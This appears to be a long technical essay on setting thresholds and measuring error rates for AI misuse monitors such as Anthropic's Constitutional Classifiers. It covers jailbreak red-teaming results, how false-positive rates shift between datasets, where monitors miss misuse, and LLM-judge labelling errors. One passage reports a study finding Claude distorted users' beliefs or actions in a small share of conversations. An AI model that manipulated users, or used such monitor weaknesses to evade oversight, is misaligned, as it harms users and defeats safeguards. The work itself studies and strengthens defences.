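Anthropic fixes the share of conversations that its monitor may block and looks for the threshold that catches the most misuse within that limit, as in the Neyman–Pearson rule. Google DeepMind instead weighs false alarms against misses. Anthropic has also published the resulting rates on live traffic, which are rare evidence of how much a false-positive rate can vary between sets of conversations.

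### The classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that Anthropic trains to recognise conversations about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version. Another model uses a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, to generate example conversations, and the classifiers learn from these. In a constitution for chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the chemistry of baking.

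One classifier checks what the user writes. Another scores the answer from Claude, Anthropic's language model, at every token and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Anthropic trains the classifiers with cross-entropy and sets the thresholds afterwards, the same two stages that most entries in the Higgs challenge used.

A flag blocks the exchange at once, so every false flag denies a user an answer. The first prototype was designed for robustness above all else and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. But the refusal rate was too high for a commercial service. An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and a version that covered only chemical weapons raised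 refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

### The 2025 rule

The system refuses a conversation if either classifier flags it, so false alarms from both count towards the same limit. Sharma and colleagues therefore chose the two thresholds together. They tried different pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while meeting three limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than Claude without classifiers (WildChat is a public set of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT);
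- on WildChat conversations with a single turn, a false-positive rate of at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, at most 5 percentage points more false positives than Claude alone.

With the chosen pair of thresholds, the classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for Claude alone. These attempts seem to belong to the same collection that the team used to choose the thresholds, so the 95% may be slightly high. The overfitting is probably small, because the team chose only two numbers using 5,681 attacks.

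A limit on the average refusal rate can still allow large differences between users. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic but 3.4 points on WildChat conversations about chemistry. They also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A professional chemist would therefore be refused far more often than the average user.

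The overall refusal rate can also change when the mix of topics changes. Suppose chemistry made up 5% of traffic. For the overall increase to be 0.38 points, the refusal rate on the other 95% would have to rise by 0.22 points. If chemistry's share then doubled to 10%, the overall increase would be 0.54 points, about 40% higher, with the same classifiers and thresholds.

Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals on live traffic was not statistically significant. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that rise is 19 extra refusals. Statistical significance is a poor guide to how much a false-positive rate matters to users. A sample of that size may be too small to tell such a rise from chance, but the same rise over a million conversations would mean 3,800 extra refusals.

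### The 2026 rule

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule for most of their classifiers, setting each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Anyone with the data can do this by scoring the conversations and finding the score that one in a thousand exceeds.

Like any limit on false positives, this one can be set without estimating the misuse rate. The WildChat conversations don't need to be labeled either, because nearly all of them are harmless and the few harmful ones only use up part of the 0.1%. The rule also allows a fair comparison between classifiers, since the one that catches more attacks at the same limit is better.

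Cunningham and colleagues describe low refusal rates as a condition for deploying the system, but they do not derive the 0.1% limit from a cost or from anything else. The limit is therefore a business decision about how many refusals users will tolerate. If human reviewers handled the flags, the number of reviewers could determine the limit instead. A team able to read 1,000 flags a day could handle a 0.1% flag rate on a million daily conversations.

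Meeting the limit also doesn't guarantee that the flags are worth acting on. The 2026 production system refused 0.05% of live traffic, or 500 items per million. If one item in 10,000 is misuse, a million items contain 100 acts of misuse, so even a system that caught them all would have a precision of at most 20%. At a misuse rate of one in 100,000, the ceiling is 2%. In general,

precision ≤ misuse rate / share of traffic refused.

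A precision of 2% might be tolerable for automatic refusals, because a refused user can ask something else, but banning accounts at that precision would punish 49 innocent users for every guilty one.

### Different limits for different flags

The production system is a cascade, like the one Google DeepMind tested. A small probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% to the computation required.

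In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times the share that the system refused. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in internal tests, rather than fixing a false-positive rate. They accepted that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage. The thresholds for escalation and refusal thus follow different rules, because an escalation uses some computing time, whereas a refusal leaves a user without an answer.

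### From 0.1% on WildChat to live traffic

The table shows how often each system refused live traffic.

| System | Claude model it guarded | How the threshold was set | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Opus 4 | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 0.1% of WildChat for the second stage alone | 0.036% |
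| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | 0.050% |

The first two systems both refused less live traffic than their shared target, but one refused almost twice as much as the other. The rates come from the first week after each deployment, though Cunningham and colleagues also describe the production figure as the result of the month-long trial. Because the systems guarded different models at different times, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the classifiers and how much from the traffic.

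Chance may partly explain why the rates fell. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many WildChat conversations they used. If they used 10,000, only ten conversations determined each threshold, and the resulting rate would have a standard error of about 32% of its value. The fall to 0.073% would then be less than one standard error, and the fall to 0.038% would be about two. With 100,000 conversations, the standard error would be 10%, too small to explain either fall.

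The production system's 0.05% and the 0.38% of 2025 measure different things, though Cunningham and colleagues call the first substantially lower. The 0.38% is the increase over Claude's own refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers tested there covered only chemical weapons and had to meet three looser limits. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system flagged in a month of traffic to another model, and a conversation can contain many queries.

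The first row of the table is a better baseline for judging the new design. Anthropic's own rebuild of the older design, with its threshold at 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073%. That is already about a fifth of 0.38%, so most of the apparent improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% came with changes in the thresholds, the training and the method of measurement, before the new architecture.

The new design seems harder to break. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and only one in 198,000 attempts on the production system. At the older design's rate, we would expect about 3.7 in that many attempts, so the result is encouraging but could still be luck.

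### Two public data sets, two false-positive rates

Live traffic is private, so outsiders can't examine these gaps more closely, but Karne (2026) repeated the comparison with public data in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. The paper set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public set of conversations with language models. Chance would account for a relative error of only about 10% in the WildChat rate, because 100 flagged prompts determine each threshold.

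Karne filtered both sets the same way, but they still differed. English made up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers left where personal details had been removed. Karne does not test which difference mattered. In the other direction, thresholds set to keep false positives to 1% on LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat.

With those stricter thresholds, the monitors missed more misuse. Karne counted misses among 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma 4, the target model, refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Setting the threshold on LMSYS instead of WildChat raised misses from 177 to 258 for one monitor, WildGuard, and from 245 to 330 for another, Qwen3Guard. An operator who doesn't know which data set is closer to its own traffic risks either getting two to four times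 as many false alarms as planned or catching much less misuse.

The study's main finding is that, at the 1% limit, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For text classifiers, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large. A catch rate measured on all harmful requests therefore overstates how much harm the monitor prevents. This problem affected Anthropic's 2025 sweep less, because Claude on its own blocked only 14% of the attacks in the test.

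Karne reports the misses at six false-positive limits between 0.1% and 10%, which lets us work out the limit a physicist might have picked. When misuse is rare and the rates are known, the significance is highest where catch rate/√(false-positive rate) peaks. For the 344 requests, this ratio peaks at a limit of 0.5% for two of the monitors, 1% for one and 2% for the other four. WildGuard, for example, catches 13% of the requests at a limit of 0.1%, 36% at 0.5% and 61% at 2%, so its ratio rises from 4.2 to 5.1 and then falls to 4.3.

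The significance rule would thus allow these monitors between five and 20 times as many false alarms as Anthropic's limit of 0.1%. At 0.1%, each of the seven would miss at least 87% of the requests. Anthropic can use such a low limit because its classifiers have a narrower job and do it better. A limit that works for one monitor could make another almost useless, so an operator can't simply copy a published limit.

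### A benchmark that avoids the misuse rate

Researchers who compare monitors also have to choose a threshold. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some of them harmful. They reject the usual summary score, F1 (2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the catch rate), because precision depends on how much misuse the test contains.

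One of their monitors caught 95.6% of 1,059 harmful transcripts with its false-positive rate limited to 10%. If it flagged 10% of the 525 harmless transcripts, its F1 score on the test would be 0.95. At a misuse rate of one in 10,000, the same error rates would give an F1 score of 0.002.

Pramod and colleagues instead report the catch rate at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, and say that in practice human review capacity should set the limit. Their 10% limit is a hundred times Anthropic's 0.1%, and on a million harmless tasks it would allow 100,000 false alarms, which few review teams could handle.

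Some of the monitors could not have met a much lower false-positive limit. They score each step from 1 to 10, so many transcripts tie and only a few false-positive rates are possible. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none, and no rate in between was possible. Another monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless transcripts in one test, so every threshold that flagged anything had a false-positive rate of at least 63%. A developer who wants a low limit needs a monitor with finer scores.

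The benchmark also has a timing score, which is the share of harmful transcripts where the monitor first flags the agent after its first harmful commitment and before it completes the harmful goal. In the main results, Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold with the best timing score on the evaluation data, subject to the 10% limit. They also repeated the test 500 times with thresholds set using separate harmless transcripts. The timing score fell by an average of 0.12, while the catch rate hardly changed.

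Most of that loss has little to do with an uncertain false-positive rate. Lowering a threshold never reduces the catch rate, but it can reduce the timing score by making the first flag come too early. The best threshold for timing is therefore often stricter than the 10% limit requires. A rule that uses only harmless transcripts can't identify that threshold, so it picks the lowest one the limit allows. Fixing thresholds separately still changed the ranking. A monitor given the agent's whole history led a simpler one by 0.43 to 0.33 in the main results, but trailed it by 0.26 to 0.33 on average with separately fixed thresholds.

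### The gaps as a systematic uncertainty

A physicist would describe all these gaps with ρ, the relative error in the expected background. If an operator expects the false-positive rate from the calibration data to hold elsewhere, the error is

ρ = |actual rate − expected rate| / expected rate.

| Monitors | Expected rate | Actual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's separate classifiers, WildChat to live traffic | 0.1% | 0.073% | 27% too low |
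| Anthropic's exchange classifier, WildChat to live traffic | 0.1% | 0.038% | 62% too low |
| Karne's seven, WildChat to LMSYS | 1% | 2.0–3.6% | 100–260% too high |
| Karne's seven, LMSYS to WildChat | 1% | 0.2–0.5% | 50–80% too low |
| Pramod and colleagues, same source | 10% | 1.3–13.0% | 87% too low to 30% too high |

The live rates include any misuse that the classifiers caught, so the false-positive rates were somewhat lower still. The Iris probe's rate on coding sessions was 89% below its target, and Gao's rates were 87% to 100% above theirs, which are errors of similar size.

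The error in the last row is mostly due to chance. Pramod and colleagues set each threshold on only about 58 harmless transcripts, so about six transcripts determined each threshold, and chance alone gives an error of around 40%. Tied scores probably explain much of the outlier at 1.3%. A larger calibration set from the same source would reduce the error due to chance, but the errors in the other rows would remain.

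A bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) helps to separate the two kinds of error. If an operator sets a threshold for a false-positive rate of q on m independent harmless examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate on traffic from the same source is no more than

q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With Karne's 10,000 prompts, a target rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the rate is 2.4%. This bound shrinks as the number of prompts, m, grows. The highest rate on LMSYS was 3.6%, but the bound doesn't apply there because the LMSYS prompts came from a different source.

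An operator who has seen such shifts before can correct for the usual shift, but not for the differences between monitors. The live rates for Anthropic's first two systems average 0.056%, and each is about 32% from that average. Karne's seven monitors span about 29% on either side of 2.8%. A ρ of roughly 30% seems a reasonable guess for a new monitor after a correction, though it comes from very few systems. That is enough to overwhelm a significance calculation. The production system makes 500 refusals per million, and 30% of that is 150, which is more than all the misuse in that traffic at a rate of one in 10,000.

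Errors can be larger when the kind of traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that flags AI agents' replies by their similarity to other text. During calibration it flagged none of 192 harmless replies, which is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 1.6%. On new harmless tasks with different wording and document formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's. The stricter threshold had also cut the first model's correct detections from 11 of 19 to one. No finite ρ describes this case, because the expected rate was zero.

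*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to stay within its false-positive limit on new harmless traffic. It warns that curated test prompts can differ substantially from what real users write. Anthropic's use of WildChat avoids most of this problem because real users wrote those conversations, but they were talking to a different company's model.

An automatic alarm can warn an operator that traffic has changed, but it also needs calibration. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets one alarm's threshold using only 50 streams of unchanged traffic, so the two most extreme streams largely determine it. An alternative alarm avoids that step, but its guarantee assumes that the order of the traffic carries no information, and the long sessions and sudden spikes in real traffic break this assumption.

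The simplest remedy for an operator with a false-positive limit is to measure the flag rate on live traffic and adjust the threshold. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share flagged is usually close to the false-positive rate, and it is never less than the share of traffic falsely flagged. If the system refuses 0.038% of traffic and the operator will accept 0.1%, the operator can lower the threshold after a day's traffic without knowing why the estimate from WildChat was wrong.

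The same measurement isn't enough for a significance calculation. It gives the total number of live flags, s + b, where s is the number of true flags and b the number of false ones, but testing for an excess requires b on its own. If the operator used the total as the estimate of b, any misuse would be counted as background and the excess would disappear. To separate the two, the operator would need people to check a sample of the flags, or some other source of labels.

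## Measuring rare violations with imperfect AI labels

An operator needs a labelled sample of real traffic to measure the misuse rate. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use a language model, often called a judge. The judge also makes mistakes, and when violations are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real violations.

### Weighted sampling at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has measured violations of its content policies every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating content.

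If one view in 10,000 is violating, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about one violation. Pinterest therefore draws each item with a probability p proportional to

views × (risk score + ε).

The risk score comes from the classifiers Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. A language model then labels each item 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. To undo the deliberate bias of the sample, the estimate divides by p:

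prevalence = Σ(views × label / p) / Σ(views / p).

With these probabilities, each item's weight is roughly proportional to 1/score. A violation with a score of 0.02 counts about 40 times as much as one with a score of 0.8, because items with such low scores are sampled much less often.

Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse in a simulation, the 95% interval became 63% wider, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the scores is more dangerous. Weighting the sample by the score raised the share of violations in it from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20% but made the interval wider than using no scores, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

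On real traffic, the weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential but says it can reliably detect relative changes as small as 5% in one policy area with 10,000 labels a day, 6% in a second with 50,000, and 6.5% in a third with 100,000.

That precision probably depends on violations being fairly common. If changes are measured from one week to the next, as in the paper's formula, detecting a 5% change takes roughly 900 violations in each day's sample. With 10,000 labels and the 10.8-fold enrichment reported for that policy area, finding that many would require an underlying rate of about 0.8%. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same sample would contain about 11 violations, and the 95% interval for that day's rate would be about ±60% of the estimate.

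These intervals cover only the error from sampling. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true rate is 0.1% and the language model catches 90% of violations but wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless items, the measured rate will be 90% too high. Labelling more items would narrow the interval without correcting this error. They also say that inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic often cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does.

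### Correcting for wrong labels

The standard remedy comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. The share of items that a judge or monitor flags is a mixture of true and false flags:

flagged share = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate).

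*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges, using human-labelled examples to estimate the two error rates.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how fragile a corrected rate can be. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had caught 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about −5% to 10%.

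Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 uninfected women. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and −1% if two had.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the correction often produced negative rates in surveys of COVID-19 infection, and they object that its usual intervals treat the test's accuracy as known. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar points made by different peer reviewers, sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flags less than 3.2% of pairs. That cutoff is the classifier's estimated false-positive rate, based on three errors in 94 examples. The actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is weak evidence that no pairs are similar.

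### Why the correction fails for rare misuse

Suppose the true misuse rate is 0.01%, and a monitor has a catch rate of 21.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 0.0521% of traffic, of which 0.0500 percentage points are false flags and 0.0021 are true ones. If the operator knows the catch rate and false-positive rate exactly, the correction recovers the 0.01%.

If the operator's figure for the false-positive rate is wrong by 10%, or 0.005 percentage points, the estimated violation rate shifts by about 0.023 percentage points, more than twice the true rate. This happens because the correction divides the error by 0.2145, the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate.

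| False-positive rate the operator assumes | Estimated misuse rate |
|---|---|
| 0.045% (10% too low) | 0.033% |
| 0.050% (correct) | 0.010% |
| 0.055% (10% too high) | −0.013% |

A 10% error in the catch rate would do far less harm, moving the estimate by only about 10%, to roughly 0.009% or 0.011%.

The physicists' ceiling on significance, s/(ρb), reflects the same limit. For this monitor, when ρ is 10%, the ceiling and the ratio of the true misuse rate to the shift in the estimate are both 0.43. An operator who can't distinguish the excess flags from an error in the background also can't use them to measure the misuse rate.

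To estimate the misuse rate to within 20%, the operator would need to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.9% of its value. Random variation alone means that this would take about 52,000 false flags, and therefore over 100 million items known to be harmless. Those items would also have to resemble current traffic closely. False-positive rates have differed by far more than 0.9% between data sets, and a 30% error in the false-positive rate would shift the misuse estimate by 0.07 percentage points, seven times the true misuse rate.

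Labelling errors cancel out in a comparison of one month with the next only if the error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a similar assumption by using one set of judge error rates to correct a comparison of two language models. On biology questions, the corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence, because the judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. For the monitor above, a 10% rise in the false-positive rate between two months would look like a tripling of misuse.

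Dobi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by estimating the labeller's error rates on a subsample of the same traffic. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, and correct it only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If the measured rate is one in 10,000, that threshold is a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a labeller's false-positive rate is below that threshold, it would have to label about 300,000 harmless items without a single false positive.

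### When a judge flags nothing

A monitor can also have a low flag rate because it misses violations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check, which includes a language-model judge, decides whether each test conversation passes. It failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In an overlapping batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic check caught two of them.

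With no flags at all, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. Setting an upper limit on the true rate requires knowing the catch rate. If the catch rate were 20%, zero flags in 100 conversations would be compatible with defects in about 15% of them. If the catch rate might be zero, the lack of flags puts no limit on the true rate.

The judge's notes described many of the defects. The judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the pass-or-fail decision depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on these notes. The judge also had no suitable category for mistakes in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". An operator who used the notes to estimate the flagging system's catch rate would have badly overestimated it.

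The exact catch rates may not apply elsewhere, because the study covers one agent and its simulated conversations contained an unusually large share of the difficult cases the check was worst at. The defects were also much more common than misuse is. But an unknown catch rate would be at least as serious a problem for a misuse monitor, because attackers try to lower it.

### How many items people must review

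Reviewing the flags is the cheapest improvement. If people check enough of them to learn the precision, the operator can calculate

true rate = flagged share × precision / catch rate,

which does not require the false-positive rate. With a precision of 4.1%, the monitor above gives 0.0521% × 4.1% / 21.5%, or 0.01%. The catch rate is then the main uncertainty. Tests on known attacks may overstate it, since real attackers may use methods that the tests lack, and the only way to find the misuse that a monitor misses is to look at unflagged traffic.

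For a simple random sample, the number of items needed to estimate a rate π to within 20%, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × (1 − π) / (0.2² × π) ≈ 96/π.

If one in 10,000 items is misuse, estimating that rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires reviewing about 960,000 items, of which about 96 would be misuse. At one minute per item, the review would take 16,000 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work for one person. If the 20% were one standard error instead of the margin of a 95% interval, 250,000 items would be enough.

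Choosing items by the monitor's scores reduces the work by an amount that depends on where the missed misuse lies. The table compares three plans that all reach ±20%.

| Plan | Items to review |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all traffic | 960,000 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged traffic | 770,000 |
| Separate samples of the top 1% of scores and the rest, if the top 1% contains 80% of misuse | 274,000 |

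The flags save only about a fifth of the work because this monitor misses 78.5% of misuse. In the third plan, about 228,000 of the reviews would come from the low-scoring 99% of traffic and would find only about five acts of misuse, so few that the interval itself would be rough. An enrichment of 6 to 11 times, as at Pinterest, could reduce the total to between 90,000 and 160,000 reviews if the weights of the misuse found were fairly even.

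Whoever chooses the items also has to record each one's probability of selection. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. Data collected this way can show what kinds of violations occur, but we can't estimate their rate from it without the selection probabilities.

PPI++, one of the methods that Fiedler examines, takes the misuse rate in a random, human-labelled sample and adjusts it if the monitor flags a larger or smaller share of that sample than of all traffic. It doesn't need a false-positive rate from another data set. But flags from the monitor above predict misuse so poorly that the adjustment would reduce the number of human labels needed by less than 1%.

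Human reviewers make mistakes too. When two people independently checked 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that the first had also found. If one in 10,000 items is misuse, a reviewer who wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless items as misuse would double the measured rate. Checking every item labelled as misuse a second time would remove most of these errors with little work, since a sample of 960,000 would contain only about 200 such items. Missed misuse is harder to correct, because someone would have to read the rest of the sample again.

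A language model could label the sample first, and people could then check the items it flagged. Pinterest's system handles over a million items a day, so a sample of 960,000 is feasible. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless items, people would have about 1,050 items to check, 960 of them false alarms. The resulting estimate would be too low by the share of misuse the model missed, which would be at most 20% if the model was known to catch at least 80%. Without the human check, false alarms could cause an error many times the true rate.

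### Rates that AI companies have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. About 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are 0.15% and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or plans, and 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI gives no uncertainty intervals but warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve. In a footnote, it compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

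*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, does give intervals. The researchers used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. They found evidence that Claude had actually distorted users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and led users to act against their values in 0.018%.

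Their intervals don't account for classifier errors. A screening step discards about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which could make the rates about 10% too low. For the 0.018% rate, that error is almost as large as the sampling error. False positives could matter more. The classifier also rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 0.05% of conversations without that potential, about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe would be false positives.

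OpenAI has also published rates for harmful answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade answers from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The table shows some of these results beside the others, all converted to rates per 100,000. The intervals for GPT-5.4 are calculated from the sample size.

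| What the figure counts | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 10 | Not given |
| OpenAI: messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 50 | Not given |
| Sharma and colleagues: conversations with distorted actions | 18 | 16–21 |
| Sharma and colleagues: conversations with distorted beliefs | 48 | 45–52 |
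| Williams and colleagues: answers helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 13–19 |
| Williams and colleagues: answers helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 9–14 |
| Williams and colleagues: answers supporting extremism | 4.6 | 3–6 |

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict the GPT-5.4 rates by having the model answer messages that users had sent to its predecessor. The forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the later measurement exactly, at 15.9 per 100,000, but the forecast for extremism was 1.3 and the measured rate was 4.6. Across three models and all categories, including dishonest behaviour, forecasts from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The same grader produced the forecasts and the measurements, so a match doesn't show that its labels were right. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 10 of the 15.9 cases of violent wrongdoing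 would be false.

None of these figures is a misuse rate. OpenAI's 2025 estimates cover people in distress, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded users with malicious intent. Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring one, but their sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, access through the API (the interface for other companies' software) and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People planning misuse may be more likely than others to use those options.

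Their figures also count harmful answers, whereas a monitor on incoming requests would have to handle every attempt. If GPT-5.4 refused half of all requests for help with violent wrongdoing, attempts would make up about one message in 3,100, and if it refused 99%, about one in 63.

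## A worked example of a significance-chosen threshold for a misuse monitor

Published figures leave it unclear how much misuse a monitor would face, so a comparison of threshold rules has to use assumed numbers. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of a significance-chosen threshold on an AI misuse monitor.

Recent work on monitors sets thresholds by other rules. Alfano et al. and Pramod et al. limit the false-positive rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods and finds that calibrating a single threshold is a simple and effective way to get a guarantee during deployment. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which trains classifiers to guard language models, picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the catch rate minus the false-positive rate.

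The closest use of significance in computer security is a test of whole detection rules. Attackers inside a company's network often search its directory of users and computers through a protocol called LDAP. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) tests whether each of its signatures, fixed patterns that may reveal such searches, matches malicious queries more often than chance would explain. All 54 signatures passed with p-values below 0.001. The paper uses the test to choose which signatures to keep, not to set a threshold on a score.

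Physicists still use the rule. *Study of enhancing the signal-background separation for the Higgs boson production* (2026) scans a neural network's possible thresholds for the one with the highest significance, then relaxes the threshold if that peak fails two further conditions. Applying the same scan to an invented monitor can show how it would affect misuse detection.

### Four rules for one monitor

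Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a week, of which 1,000 are misuse. The monitor's scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless exchanges and 2.5 for misuse. These are raw scores, which can take any value, not just those between 0 and 1.

The invented monitor scores a random misuse exchange higher than a random harmless one about 96% of the time. Researchers call this probability the AUC and often use it to summarise a classifier's performance. The Iris probe of Alfano and colleagues has an AUC of 0.962 on a test of single requests, so by this measure the invented monitor is about as good as a real one.

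Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold of t then gives

catch rate = 1 − Φ(t − 2.5) and false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t).

The likelihood ratio of an exchange that scores exactly t is the height of the misuse curve divided by the height of the harmless curve:

likelihood ratio = exp(2.5t − 3.125).

These formulas give the threshold for each rule. For example, an exchange is more likely than not to be misuse if its likelihood ratio exceeds 9,999, the prior odds against misuse. The threshold for this rule is therefore (ln 9,999 + 3.125)/2.5, or 4.93.

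The table compares four rules. Google DeepMind's error weights imply a likelihood-ratio threshold of 10, which at this misuse rate amounts to weighting one miss as heavily as 1,000 false alarms. The false-positive limit of 0.05% matches the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' production system refuses. A probability of one half is the default threshold in scikit-learn.

| Rule | Threshold | Misuse caught, out of 1,000 | False alarms a week | Share of flags that are true | AMS |
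|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio above 10 | 2.17 | 629 | 149,600 | 0.4% | 1.62 |
| False-positive rate of 0.05% | 3.29 | 215 | 5,000 | 4.1% | 3.01 |
| Highest AMS | 4.20 | 45 | 133 | 25% | 3.67 |
| Probability above one half | 4.93 | 7 | 4 | 65% | 3.03 |

Maximising significance gives a threshold of 4.20 and an AMS of 3.67, compared with 3.29 and 3.01 under the 0.05% limit. If the false-positive rate is known exactly, the operator would expect to reach 5 standard deviations after about 13 days instead of 19. But the monitor catches 4.5% of misuse instead of 21%, so it misses an extra 170 acts of misuse every week.

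The result agrees with Kotłowski's formula for the probability at which the ideal classifier starts to flag. With 44.6 true and 133.4 false flags, the formula gives

c = 1 − (133.4/44.6) × ln(1 + 44.6/133.4) ≈ 14%.

An exchange that scores 4.20 has a likelihood ratio of about 1,600, which gives a 14% probability of misuse. Setting the threshold at 4.20 treats a miss as only about six times as bad as a false alarm.

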